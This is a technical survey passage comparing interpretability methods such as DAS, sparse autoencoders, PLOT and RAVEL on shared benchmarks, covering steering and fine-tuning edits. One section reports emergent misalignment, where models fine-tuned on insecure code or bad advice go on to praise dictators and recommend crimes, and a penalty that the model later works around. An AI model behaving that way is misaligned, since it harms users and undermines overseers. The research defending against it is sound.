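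A representation that seems non-linear can also prove linear when researchers choose better variables, so a failed search for a linear representation may just mean that they chose the wrong ones. In 2023, Li and colleagues described the squares of an Othello board as black or white, and reported that a small model trained on the game represented the board non-linearly. Nanda and colleagues then found a linear representation by describing each square as belonging to the current player or to the opponent.

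Researchers who allow only linear maps also can't test whether representations are linear, because they have already assumed it. Sutter and colleagues suggest comparing several kinds of map on the same network, and otherwise deciding case by case. Linear maps are sensible if there is independent reason to expect linear encoding. Without such a reason, researchers have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity.

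Untrained copies of a model can help with this choice because they show how much a kind of map can achieve without any learned structure. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the eight-layer RevNet scored nearly the same on the trained and untrained copies, so its high score is no evidence that the model learned the algorithm. The orthogonal map scored much higher on the trained copy, so its score is more informative. The comparison still needs care because training also changes how accessible information is in general. For the two smallest models, the RevNet scored higher on the untrained copies than on the trained ones, although neither could do the task.

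## Learned subspaces against feature dictionaries on a shared benchmark

Most of the experiments so far tested one method at a time, each with its own task, model and input pairs, so we can't rank the methods by their scores. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, fixes these choices. Its causal-variable track gives every method the same high-level causal model and swaps, and scores most tasks by IIA.

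### Tasks, swaps and candidate features

The track covers the name task from GPT-2, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, school science questions in the same format, and facts about cities. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark includes a model on a task only if the model answers at least 75% of the questions correctly.

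In the benchmark data, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), each base input comes with fixed source inputs, so everyone tests on the same swaps. The training sets range from 110 examples for the colour questions to 100,000 for the cities. For most tasks, half of the test set is hidden. To be scored on it, researchers upload their alignment map, its inverse and the coordinates they assign to the variable. The hidden half for the name task contains names and objects that don't occur in the public data, so a map that memorised particular names would fail there.

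Every method turns an activation into a list of candidate features, swaps some of them and converts the result back. The candidates differ:

- The simplest baseline swaps the whole vector.
- Another uses single neurons and learns a mask that selects which of them to swap. Like the boundaries in Boundless DAS, the mask starts out soft and hardens during training.
- A third learns the same kind of mask over principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most.
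- The SAE version learns a mask over dictionary entries, and the decoder turns the edited entries back into an activation.
- DAS has no fixed list of candidates, because it learns the directions themselves.

The masks and DAS both train on the algorithm's counterfactual answers. Mask training uses them only to select existing features, whereas DAS also uses them to learn the directions.

### Scores on multiple choice and addition

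One of the colour questions states that a box is brown and asks what colour it is, with "brown" as option D. The algorithm first finds the position of the correct option, here the fourth, and then looks up the letter at that position. Swaps can separate these two variables if the source uses different letters. For example, if the source's options are labelled Q, R, S and T and the second is correct, copying the position into the base should change the answer to B, the base's second letter, while copying the letter should change it to R.

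The table shows IIA in percent, averaged over layers and types of source input, with the best layer in brackets.

| Features swapped | Gemma, letter | Gemma, position | Llama, letter | Llama, position | Qwen, letter | Qwen, position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 95 (97) | 77 (93) | 94 (100) | 77 (91) | 86 (95) | 78 (100) |
| Neurons | 84 (99) | 63 (84) | 86 (100) | 66 (73) | 46 (94) | 60 (99) |
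| Principal components | 57 (96) | 52 (81) | 65 (99) | 53 (74) | 22 (76) | 54 (100) |
| SAE entries | 73 (90) | 51 (65) | 80 (99) | 58 (65) | – | – |
| Whole vector | 61 (100) | 44 (77) | 77 (100) | 46 (68) | 35 (99) | 49 (99) |

DAS has the highest average in every column. The best-layer scores for the letter are not very informative because swapping the whole vector already gives 99–100%. Near the output, the activation presumably contains little besides the source's answer, so copying all of it does no harm. The position is a harder test in Gemma and Llama, where the best whole-vector swaps reach only 77% and 68%, and DAS reaches 93% and 91%.

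For the addition problems, the variable is the carried digit. DAS again had the best average in Llama, at 54%, ahead of neurons (47%) and SAE entries (38%). In Gemma, no method averaged more than 33%, and DAS was slightly behind all three masks. So DAS doesn't find a good subspace for every variable, even when the model solves the task.

SAE entries had lower averages than neurons in all twelve comparisons: four on the colour task, two on the carried digit and six on the city facts below. When we compare best layers instead, SAE entries lead in three of the twelve, by one point each.

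### What the SAE result means

The gap between DAS and SAEs is partly a result of the test design. DAS fits its directions to the same variable the benchmark tests, whereas an SAE learns its dictionary entries without a target. The project page for *MIB* describes the goal as aligning representations with "specific known causal variables". The scores therefore measure how precisely a method can isolate a variable someone has already named, not how well a dictionary could suggest one nobody had thought of.

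Different training can't explain the SAE's results against neurons, though, because neurons are also a fixed list and the same kind of mask selects from them. If the SAE had separated concepts that neurons mix together, the mask should have found better features in the dictionary than among the neurons. The SAE's low scores could also come from reconstruction errors or from the particular dictionary, since another training run would have learned partly different entries.

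The ranking below DAS is also less settled than it looks in the benchmark table. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) repeated the colour task on Gemma with five random seeds and chose the best layer on separate data. Averaged over the two variables, neurons scored 72% (against about 92% for the best layers in the benchmark table), SAE entries 76% (about 78%), principal components 86% (about 89%) and DAS 90% (about 95%). Neurons changed the most, dropping about 20 points and falling behind SAE entries. DAS scored highest both times, but the claim that SAE entries are no better than neurons depends on the set-up.

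### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

A swap can succeed by copying too much. For example, replacing all of a model's information about Paris with its information about Tokyo changes the continent, but it also changes other attributes, such as the country. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset to detect this. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes.

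Suppose the source is "Tokyo is a large city" and we swap a subspace that supposedly carries the continent. With "Paris is in the continent of" as the base, the model should now answer "Asia". With "People in Paris speak" as the base, it should still answer "French". Huang and colleagues call the share of successes on the first kind of prompt the Cause score. The share on the second kind, averaged over all the other attributes, is the Iso (isolation) score. The overall score is

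$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

The comparison used Llama 2 7B, with swaps made at the last token of the entity's name. One test used entities that hadn't appeared in training, and the other used new prompts. The table gives the best score over all layers, in percent.

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
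| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Neurons with a mask | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Neurons with a mask, trained for isolation | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS trained for isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The table lacks a baseline. A method that changed nothing would score about 50%, because its Cause score would be near zero and its Iso score would be perfect. The SAE scored slightly below that, and ordinary DAS scored only six or seven points above it. Reconstruction error may have lowered the SAE's score. Huang and colleagues also chose the SAE entries with a linear classifier, without checking during training what swapping them would do.

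Ordinary DAS is not trained to isolate anything, because its loss only rewards changing the target attribute. The subspace it found for a city's continent also changed the time zone in 62% of cases. Huang and colleagues therefore added a second set of training examples, in which the prompt asks about another attribute and the right answer is the base's own:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}} + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{A^* \neq A} \mathcal{L}_{\text{Iso}}(A^*)$$

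Here $A$ is the target attribute and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all attributes. This version, multi-task DAS, had the best results with subspaces of about 4% of the dimensions. Larger subspaces generally raised the Cause score but lowered the Iso score.

No supervised method could change a city's country without affecting its language, or its latitude without affecting its longitude, but language and continent were separable. Since five methods with different training objectives failed on the same pairs, Huang and colleagues think the model connects the attributes in each pair. A low score can therefore reflect these connections as well as a poor method. Isolation also depended on the layer, with the Iso score for a city's country rising from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

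The benchmark uses the part of this dataset about cities, with country, continent and language as variables. As *Programmable Semantic Interventions* explains, half of its test pairs ask about the attribute that the swap should change, so doing nothing again scores about 50%. The averages over layers, in percent, are:

| Features swapped | Gemma, continent | Gemma, country | Gemma, language | Llama, continent | Llama, country | Llama, language |
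|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 75 | 57 | 62 | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| Neurons | 66 | 53 | 54 | 68 | 53 | 58 |
| Principal components | 63 | 47 | 50 | 62 | 48 | 53 |
| SAE entries | 64 | 49 | 53 | 64 | 50 | 55 |
| Whole vector | 48 | 49 | 45 | 53 | 47 | 47 |

DAS scores highest in every column, but for the country variable it averages only seven or eight points above the baseline of making no change, and the SAE entries do no better than that baseline.

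### Supervised dictionaries as a reference for SAEs

Comparing an SAE with DAS leaves open how well any dictionary could do. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, estimate this by building a dictionary with labels. They use GPT-2's name task, in which three attributes describe each prompt: the indirect object, the subject and the order of the names. Each value of each attribute gets one vector, the average activation over prompts with that value minus the overall average. For the indirect object "Mary", this is

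$$u_{IO=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid IO = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

where $a$ is the activation. The overall average plus three such vectors, one for each attribute, approximates the activation for any prompt. To change the indirect object from Mary to Alice, we subtract the vector for Mary and add the one for Alice. The edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same next word as when it receives the real activation from a prompt with only that name changed.

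An SAE has no entry labelled "Mary", and several of its entries may represent the name in different contexts. Makelov and colleagues therefore use a search to choose up to two entries to remove or add, so that the edited activation comes as close as possible to the real one. This search could make a poor dictionary look good. An SAE with a separate entry for every combination of names and order, about 100,000 in all, could make any edit by exchanging a single entry, even though no entry would represent a single name or the order by itself. To detect this, they also measure how much of the reconstruction the removed entries made up.

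Some SAEs were trained only on prompts from the name task. GPT-2 could still do the task when reconstructions from standard SAEs replaced its activations, but edits with these SAEs worked much less well than with the supervised dictionary. Two newer designs did nearly as well as the supervised dictionary, especially the top-k SAE, which keeps a fixed number of entries active. A control SAE with untrained decoder directions did much worse, so the learned entries were useful.

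These conditions favoured the SAEs. In the name task, little varies besides the two names and their order, and Makelov and colleagues set the top-k SAE to three active entries to match the three attributes. Standard SAEs trained on general web text, which are closer to what a researcher would have when looking for an unexpected concept, did worse on both reconstruction and editing. The study therefore shows that an SAE can separate known attributes when its training data isolate them, but it does not show that an SAE trained on general text will do so. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that people chose the attributes, that the prompts follow templates, and that building a supervised dictionary for each new task takes work.

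### The cost of searching, and a cheaper way to choose a layer

DAS needs a separate fit for every layer, position and subspace size that a researcher wants to try. On the colour task, Chang and colleagues searched all 26 layers of Gemma, using only the last token. Finding the two variables took about eight and a half hours.

Their method, PLOT, avoids most of this training by first comparing the effects of swaps. For a set of base and source pairs, it records how the algorithm's output changes when a variable takes its source value, and how the network's output probabilities change when each candidate site takes its source value. A site can be a whole layer, a block of neurons or a group of principal components. Each list of changes is called an effect signature.

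Suppose swapping a variable changes the algorithm's answer on the first and third of three pairs, so its signature is (1, 0, 1). One site has the signature (0.9, 0.1, 0.8) and another has (0.1, 0.9, 0). The squared distances from the variable's signature are 0.06 and 2.62, so the first site is a much better match.

PLOT makes all these matches together with optimal transport, a method for moving material from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. Each variable has an equal amount of weight to distribute over the sites, and sending weight to a site costs more if the signatures differ. With $u_i$ for the signature of variable $i$ and $v_j$ for that of site $j$, the matching $\Pi$ minimises

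$$\sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\,\lVert u_i - v_j\rVert^2 + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(\Pi \,\Vert\, \mu \otimes \nu)$$

The last term favours spreading the weight evenly, and $\varepsilon$ controls how strongly. Ordinary optimal transport also requires every site to receive a fixed share of the weight. Most layers may have nothing to do with the task, so Chang and colleagues relax this requirement for Gemma.

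PLOT can use the matched sites directly, keeping those with the most weight and tuning the strength of the intervention on separate data. It can also choose a layer first, then either match smaller sites inside it or use DAS to find the subspace there. The table gives test IIA in percent and running time on the colour task.

| Method | Position | Letter | Average | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
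| Neurons with a mask | 78.8 | 66.1 | 72.5 | 14 |
| Principal components with a mask | 77.0 | 94.4 | 85.7 | 15 |
| SAE entries with a mask | 71.3 | 79.9 | 75.6 | 15 |
| Two-stage PLOT with principal components | 76.4 | 95.8 | 86.1 | 68 |
| PLOT to choose the layer, then DAS | 88.1 | 86.9 | 87.5 | 25 |
| DAS at every layer | 92.2 | 87.0 | 89.6 | 510 |

Combining PLOT with DAS cuts the time by a factor of 20 but lowers average IIA by about two points, with most of the drop on the position variable. Using PLOT alone is less attractive here, because a mask over principal components does almost as well in less than a quarter of the time. The speedup from choosing a layer first was smaller in a recurrent network that adds four-bit numbers, where both versions of DAS found the carried digits with an IIA of 99.1%, taking 15 seconds with PLOT and 55 seconds without it.

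PLOT reached an average IIA of 99.3% on the equality task in 4 seconds using single neurons and no DAS, while DAS reached 99.7% in 184 seconds. PLOT's score is surprising because the best neuron-aligned match in the original DAS paper was 73%. However, PLOT can combine neurons from several layers and move each neuron's activation past its source value. This makes its interventions more flexible than ordinary swaps, and they may produce activations that no input would cause.

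Choosing a layer by swapping it whole is also risky. A variable might occupy a small part of a layer whose other contents also affect the answer. The whole-layer swap would then give a misleading result, so DAS would never search that layer. This may be why the combined method does slightly worse on position.

### Later results

The benchmark's leaderboard stayed open, and in 2025 one team entered two extensions of DAS in a shared task that Arad and colleagues helped to organise. One extension passes the features through a small neural network during training, and the other passes them only through a function that limits their size. On Llama's city facts, both averaged 83–84% for continent, 70% for country and 72% for language, 8 to 12 points above DAS. Gains on the colour questions were smaller, and the simpler extension scored 53% on the carried digit, one point below DAS.

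Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible map may itself learn to compute the variable, a problem Sutter and colleagues demonstrated on untrained networks. But the more flexible entry, according to its description, uses its extra network only during training. If the final map is an ordinary rotation, this is less of a concern. Running the same search on an untrained copy of Llama would help show whether the problem occurs here.

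SAE developers now use the isolation test to evaluate new designs. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports an overall score of 0.717 for one SAE on Gemma 2 2B, with 0.698 for Cause and 0.736 for isolation. The original study reported 48.6%, but it used a different model and SAE, so we can't treat the difference as progress. *C²R* (2026) describes a training method that reduces the splitting of concepts across dictionary entries, but its isolation score is about the same as that of an ordinary SAE. Reducing this splitting therefore doesn't necessarily improve control over single attributes.

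A high leaderboard position also doesn't show how much of a patch's effect comes from the network's normal computation. Tanyel and Ayvaz examined 16,489 places inside networks where the effect of a DAS patch was significantly too large by their standard. At 8,800 of them, DAS was also significantly more accurate than swapping the whole activation, with a median accuracy of 33% compared with 16%. Ranking by accuracy can therefore reward patches whose effect is too large. The benchmark's name task is an exception because it measures the squared distance between the network's output scores and the expected ones, which also penalises overly large effects.

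## Predicting errors and changing behaviour when the concept is known

Once a method has located a variable in a subspace, safety researchers would like to use it to warn that an answer is probably wrong or to change the model's behaviour. Both uses also test whether the subspace carries a variable the model relies on. If it does, the subspace should help predict when the model fails, and editing it should change that variable and little else.

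### Predicting whether an answer is right

People usually predict whether a model's answer is right from the probability the model gives it, or from a probe trained on activations from right and wrong answers. Either signal can depend on features that accompany right answers only in familiar prompts. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) instead use a variable located inside the model. They reason that a model that gets familiar questions right by computing a certain variable will probably get an unfamiliar one right if it computes the variable in the same way.

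Their main method, counterfactual simulation, needs a subspace found by DAS and some familiar questions that the model answers correctly. The new question serves as the source, and the familiar ones serve as bases. Take the name task, where the variable is the position of the right name. Suppose the new prompt is "When Giulia and Marco went shopping, Marco gave a drink to", and the model answers "Giulia", the first name. The researchers copy the position subspace into a run on "When Alice and Bob cooked dinner, Alice handed a plate to". The answer there should change from "Bob" to "Alice". They repeat this with $k$ bases and compute the share of swaps that work:

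$$f(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\big\{\tau(y_i^{\text{swap}}) = \tau(y_i^{\text{expected}})\big\}$$

A low share suggests that the model reached its answer differently than usual, so the answer is less trustworthy. Unlike a probe for correctness, the method needs no examples of wrong answers.

Value probing takes less compute because it needs no swaps. It trains a linear classifier inside the subspace to tell the variable's values apart. In the price check, for example, the classifier would separate amounts above the lower bound from those below it. Its confidence on a new input is used as the forecast.

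Huang and colleagues tested these methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct with five tasks: the name task, the price check, the facts from RAVEL, MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions, and the instruction-following task UnlearnHP. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one (the AUC-ROC), so random guessing scores 0.5.

On familiar prompts, the new methods had no consistent advantage. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.999 on the name task, but an ordinary probe at the last token of the prompt beat it on the price check, 0.955 to 0.907. The differences were larger when the researchers changed details that shouldn't affect the answer. The table shows six of the ten changes, with the best of four confidence scores for each.

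| Change to the prompts | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price check, another currency | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Name task, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| RAVEL, another language | 90% → 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| RAVEL, other worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
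| MMLU, distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| UnlearnHP, rephrased prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes. Part of its advantage comes from using the located variable. With names from another language, a probe for correctness scored 0.81 when applied to that variable and 0.61 when applied to the last token. The rest of the advantage comes from the swaps.

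The gains were small on MMLU. Its questions cover subjects from law to algebra and share only their multiple-choice format, so the high-level causal model describes very little of what the network has to do. The method's score also depends on how researchers read the output. In the price check with another currency, it was 0.86 when they extracted the answer from the text, but only 0.62 when they compared the first few output tokens.

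A more basic limitation is that a wrong answer can pass the test. Suppose a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If the subspace carries "Sydney" and the patched runs all output "Sydney", the score is perfect. The good results on RAVEL suggest that wrong answers are usually less robust, but the method would miss a falsehood the model has learned firmly.

Subspaces with a higher IIA tended to predict errors better, but some in early layers had a high IIA and predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these early variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. This resembles the labelling problem from the price check, since a subspace that holds only the numbers to be compared could be intact even when the model later gets the comparison wrong.

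In practice, most warnings might still be false alarms. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but a deployed model usually makes far fewer errors. Suppose a model gives 910 right answers and 90 wrong ones, and a threshold catches 80% of the errors but also flags 20% of the right answers. The method would then flag 72 errors and 182 right answers, so only 28% of its warnings would be correct.

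### A direction for following the context or memory

A language model can answer from the text in its prompt or from what it learned in training. A system that summarises documents should follow the text but not repeat misinformation from it as fact. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for a subspace that controls which source the model uses.

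Their prompts contain a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", an instruction to follow or ignore it, and a question about the capital of France. The model's answers count as correct only if it answers "London" when told to follow the statement and "Paris" when told to ignore it, a measure the researchers call pair accuracy. Fine-tuning the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B on 2,048 examples brought its pair accuracy to about 90% or more.

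To find the relevant layers, they copied the outputs of attention layers at the last token between prompts that differed only in the instruction. Copying those from layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. But the answer from the context only became likely after layer 24, so the earlier layers probably determine which source the model uses, and later layers then retrieve the answer.

The researchers then trained a single direction $u$ at layer 16, much as DAS does. The source and the base had the same false statement and question but opposite instructions. Such a swap is ambiguous by itself, because the expected answer is also the source's own answer, and the direction might carry some information about that answer. A further experiment removes most of this doubt. The researchers deleted the instruction from the prompt and set the position along $u$ by hand:

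$$h' = (I - uu^\top)\,h + c\,u$$

The edit used $c = 6$ to make the model follow the context and $c = -6$ to make it answer from memory. These two values are the same for every question, so they can't encode an answer such as "London" or "Paris". With this edit, the model reached a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% with written instructions.

The same direction also worked in related models that had not learned the task. In the ordinary instruction-following model, it gave a pair accuracy of 73% without examples in the prompt, far above what written instructions achieved. In the base model, it beat written instructions when the prompt contained ten examples but scored 0% without them. Minder and colleagues used the same procedure to find effective directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

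In runs without edits, the gap between the two instructions' average positions along this direction had a correlation of 0.908 with pair accuracy across versions of Llama. Models that did the task well thus tended to separate the two instructions along the direction. This makes the evidence more convincing than that for the MLP direction in GPT-2, which could steer the model even though its layer contributed little in normal runs.

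It is less clear whether the direction controls only this choice. The models followed the context better when it stated the whole answer, as in "(5+1)/2 = 7", than when it changed one step, as in "5+1 = 8". The direction may therefore have more to do with copying an answer than with reasoning from the context. Minder and colleagues leave to later work the question of whether it affects other behaviour, such as following instructions in general.

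### Concept DAS

DAS needs one fixed right answer for every swap, which is awkward for ordinary text. The prompt "New York is in the country of" could continue with "the U.S.", "the United States" or "America". Concept DAS, which Bao (2026) describes in *Concept Distributed Alignment Search for Faithful Representation Steering*, avoids choosing one. It trains the patched run to match the probabilities the model gives to all possible next words on the source input. For a base $b$, a source $s$ and a target text $y$, the main term of the loss is

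$$D = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{k=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{JS}\Big(p_{\text{swap}}(\cdot \mid y_{<k},\, b)\ \Big\Vert\ p(\cdot \mid y_{<k},\, s)\Big)$$

Here $p_{\text{swap}}$ is the model's output distribution after the swap, and $y_{<k}$ is the text before word $k$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS, is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. For steering, the source prompt includes an instruction that brings out a concept, so training transfers the instruction's effect to an edit of the activations. Bao reports that this steers models effectively without damaging their general abilities.

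The method began as an attempt to improve on DAS at locating variables, but discussions with reviewers exposed a mistake in that idea. In the multiple-choice colour questions, if the right option in the source prompt is the second, copying its position into a base prompt with options A to D should make the patched run answer "B". But if the source's options are E to H, the model gives "B" almost no probability on the source prompt, so matching the source's probabilities can't train the swap to produce "B". DAS avoids this problem because it takes the target answer from the high-level causal model.

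Bao compared the methods on Gemma 2 2B, using the *MIB* benchmark. The table gives IIA in percent, averaged over layers.

| Variable | Concept DAS | DAS | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, colour questions | 89 | 95 | 61 |
| Answer position, colour questions | 63 | 77 | 44 |
| Answer letter, science questions | 93 | 88 | 63 |
| Answer position, science questions | 42 | 76 | 43 |
| Carried digit, addition | 27 | 31 | 29 |

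Concept DAS does about as well as DAS on the answer letter, which the model outputs directly. On the science questions, it finds the position no better than swapping the whole vector. Bao now presents Concept DAS as a steering method rather than a way to locate variables in an algorithm. A subspace can therefore give good control over the output without revealing anything about the steps that normally produce it.

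### Removing a subspace during fine-tuning

Steering has to be repeated every time a model runs. One can also intervene during fine-tuning, to influence what the model learns from ambiguous examples. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which, according to *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026), removes labelled concept directions from the residual stream while the model trains. If the perpendicular unit vectors in $U$ span the unwanted concept, the operation is

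$$h' = h - UU^\top h$$

The model can't use anything in this subspace to fit the training examples, so it has to learn them in another way.

An important test case is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more broadly. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked unrelated questions.

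Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, applied the removal operation to this problem in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with a reckless persona as the concept. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf ran the model on the same responses twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a cautious one. Only the description changed, so the differences between the activations reflected only that change. The main directions of these differences gave the subspace.

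After ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice, a judge model rated 27.7% of the fine-tuned model's answers to other questions as misaligned. Removing the persona subspace throughout training reduced this to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions gave 27.5%. The persona subspace overlapped with a direction associated with behaving like an assistant, so Nadaf repeated the experiment without the shared part and again got 0.0%. However, Nadaf did not match the random subspace to the persona subspace for how much of the activation it carried, which would have made the comparison harder.

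The effect depended heavily on when and how the edit was made. Removing the subspace from a model that had already learned the bad behaviour cut misalignment by only 36%. Blocking weight updates along the same subspace had no effect (26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the block). Nadaf also describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026), who pushed a smaller model away from a persona direction during training instead of removing the component along that direction. Misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, perhaps because the model learned to compensate for the push.

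Removing the subspace also removed the narrow behaviour that the training was supposed to teach. The model's score for bad advice in the trained domain fell from 0.902 before the edit to 0.000 after it. This measurement is flawed because the judge's alignment ratings determine both the narrow and broad scores, so anything that makes all answers better aligned lowers both. Even so, Nadaf had decided beforehand that the narrow behaviour should survive, and it didn't. The experiment shows that the model needs this subspace to become broadly misaligned under this training. But the edit may have removed the model's ability to play any reckless adviser, so the experiment doesn't show that the subspace is specific to the unwanted generalisation.

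A gentler approach with a feature dictionary preserved the narrow behaviour. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, selected 20 entries of an SAE at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They chose entries that changed during harmful fine-tuning and whose strength also affected misalignment when edited. During a new fine-tuning run, they penalised the model only if it moved these entries in the harmful direction. For an entry $k$ whose increase is harmful, the penalty is

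$$\max\big(0,\ z_k^{\text{new}} - z_k^{\text{original}}\big)^2$$

where $z_k$ is the entry's coefficient. Averaged over six kinds of bad advice and code, this reduced emergent misalignment by 93%. Performance on the narrow task fell by only about 4%, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points.

When training continued for more epochs, though, misalignment gradually returned, even when the researchers froze all layers after layer 20, so getting around the penalty did not require changing those layers. Putting the original model's layer-20 activations into the misaligned model during generation eliminated the misalignment. The harmful signal was therefore still passing through layer 20, apparently along directions outside the 20 entries. A new search found other entries in that layer that could also steer misalignment, and penalising these too kept it lower.

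### Separate directions can affect the same concept

An edit is selective if it changes its target concept and leaves others alone. Researchers often hope to make edits selective by giving each concept its own direction or subspace. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether that is enough. They generated sentences with four known attributes: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They then steered Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B towards each value of each attribute, such as "past tense" or "science", using the SAE dictionary entry that seemed to influence that value most.

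For each edit, probes at the last layer measured the change in the log-odds of every attribute value. The selectivity score compares the effect on the target $z_i$ with the effects on unrelated values:

$$S = \frac{|\Delta z_i|}{\sum_{j}|\Delta z_j|}$$

When the attributes were almost uncorrelated in the SAEs' training data, the average score was only 0.25 to 0.33. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. Each target has seven to nine unrelated values, so a typical side effect is about half as large as the intended one. A few entries were much more selective, scoring around 1.

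Yet when Mueller and colleagues made two edits at once, the combined effect was close to the sum of the separate effects ($R^2$ between 0.93 and 1.00). They call such edits disjoint and take this as evidence that the edits act on separate subspaces.

Edits along perpendicular directions can still affect the same concept. Suppose an edit meant to change tense moves a two-dimensional activation $(x, y)$ along $(1, 0)$, and another edit moves it along $(0, 1)$. If a later layer computes sentiment as $0.5x + y$, moving the activation 2 units along $(1, 0)$ raises sentiment by 1. The effects of the two edits also add exactly. Selectivity therefore depends on how later layers use the activation as well as on the direction of the edit.

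The same example shows that additive effects are weak evidence for separate subspaces. If later layers respond linearly, even two edits along the same direction have additive effects. We also can't assume the exact scores hold for DAS, because Mueller and colleagues steered by setting single SAE entries to five times their highest normal value, which may push activations far outside their usual range. But the distinction between separate directions and separate effects applies to any linear edit, and the side effects of ordinary DAS on RAVEL's cities are consistent with this distinction.

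Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, try to make edits more selective by training dictionary directions to be nearly perpendicular. In their mathematical model, changing feature $j$ by $\delta$ adds a term to the bound on unwanted output changes that is proportional to

$$\delta^2\sum_{k \neq j}\langle f_k, f_j\rangle^2$$

where $f_j$ and $f_k$ are the feature directions. This term is zero if the directions are perpendicular. The result assumes that the model reads each feature along the same direction that writes it, which fails in the sentiment example.

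Miller and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B around the new dictionary, so the rest of the model could adapt. After they swapped an entry for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" in a word problem, the model wrote about Aquaman and still got the right answer, 624. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems also stayed about the same. However, an edit in this adapted model is weaker evidence of how the original model worked.

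### A language edit that improved the wrong measure

Researchers can easily miss side effects if they measure only the result they want. Zhao and colleagues (2025) proposed that language-specific activity interferes with reasoning in a model's middle layers. They estimated a language subspace from translated mathematics problems, weakened it in those layers and strengthened it near the output. They reported better answers in several languages.

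Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 37 versions of this kind of edit on Qwen2.5-7B, using 250 school mathematics problems in eleven languages. Besides accuracy, they measured whether the model answered in the language of the problem. The table gives percentages for the unedited model, the edit with the highest accuracy, and the edit with the most answers that were both correct and in the right language.

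| Edit | Correct | Right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80 | 99.82 | 62.62 |
| Ten dimensions, half the usual strength | 65.75 | 80.58 | 53.82 |
| One dimension, usual strength | 64.47 | 99.31 | 64.22 |

With the ten-dimensional edit, accuracy rose by almost 3 points, but the share of answers that were both correct and in the right language fell by almost 9 points. About 12% of all answers were now correct but in the wrong language, compared with 0.2% before. The model seems to have often switched to a language in which it solves the problems more accurately. The rise in accuracy may therefore not support the theory that language interferes with reasoning, although it would seem to if accuracy were the only measure.

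The 512-token limit on answers may also have contributed. Without any edit, 79% of Telugu answers and 37% of Bengali answers reached it. English text usually needs fewer tokens, so switching to English could have allowed more answers to finish, even if the reasoning did not improve.

To test whether the gain required editing the activations, Punglia and colleagues changed only the prompt. They kept each problem in its original language but put the worked examples and the cue for the answer in English or Chinese. For Qwen2.5-7B, the Chinese version raised accuracy by 3.4 points and cut the share of answers in the original language by 95 points. Changing the prompt can therefore produce the same pattern as editing the activations. For GLM-Z1-9B, English examples combined with a request to answer in the original language raised accuracy from 70.8% to 74.6%, and 97% of the answers were in that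 language.

The edit didn't remove all language information from the model either. In a separate test on four models, the researchers deleted the ten-dimensional subspace, one layer at a time. In three of the models, a classifier trained on the original activations then identified the language only 24–36% of the time, but a new classifier trained on the edited activations was right at least 99.7% of the time. The old classifier used features in the subspace, but plenty of information about language remained outside it. Deleting high-variance directions, chosen without any language labels, reduced the old classifier's accuracy about as much.

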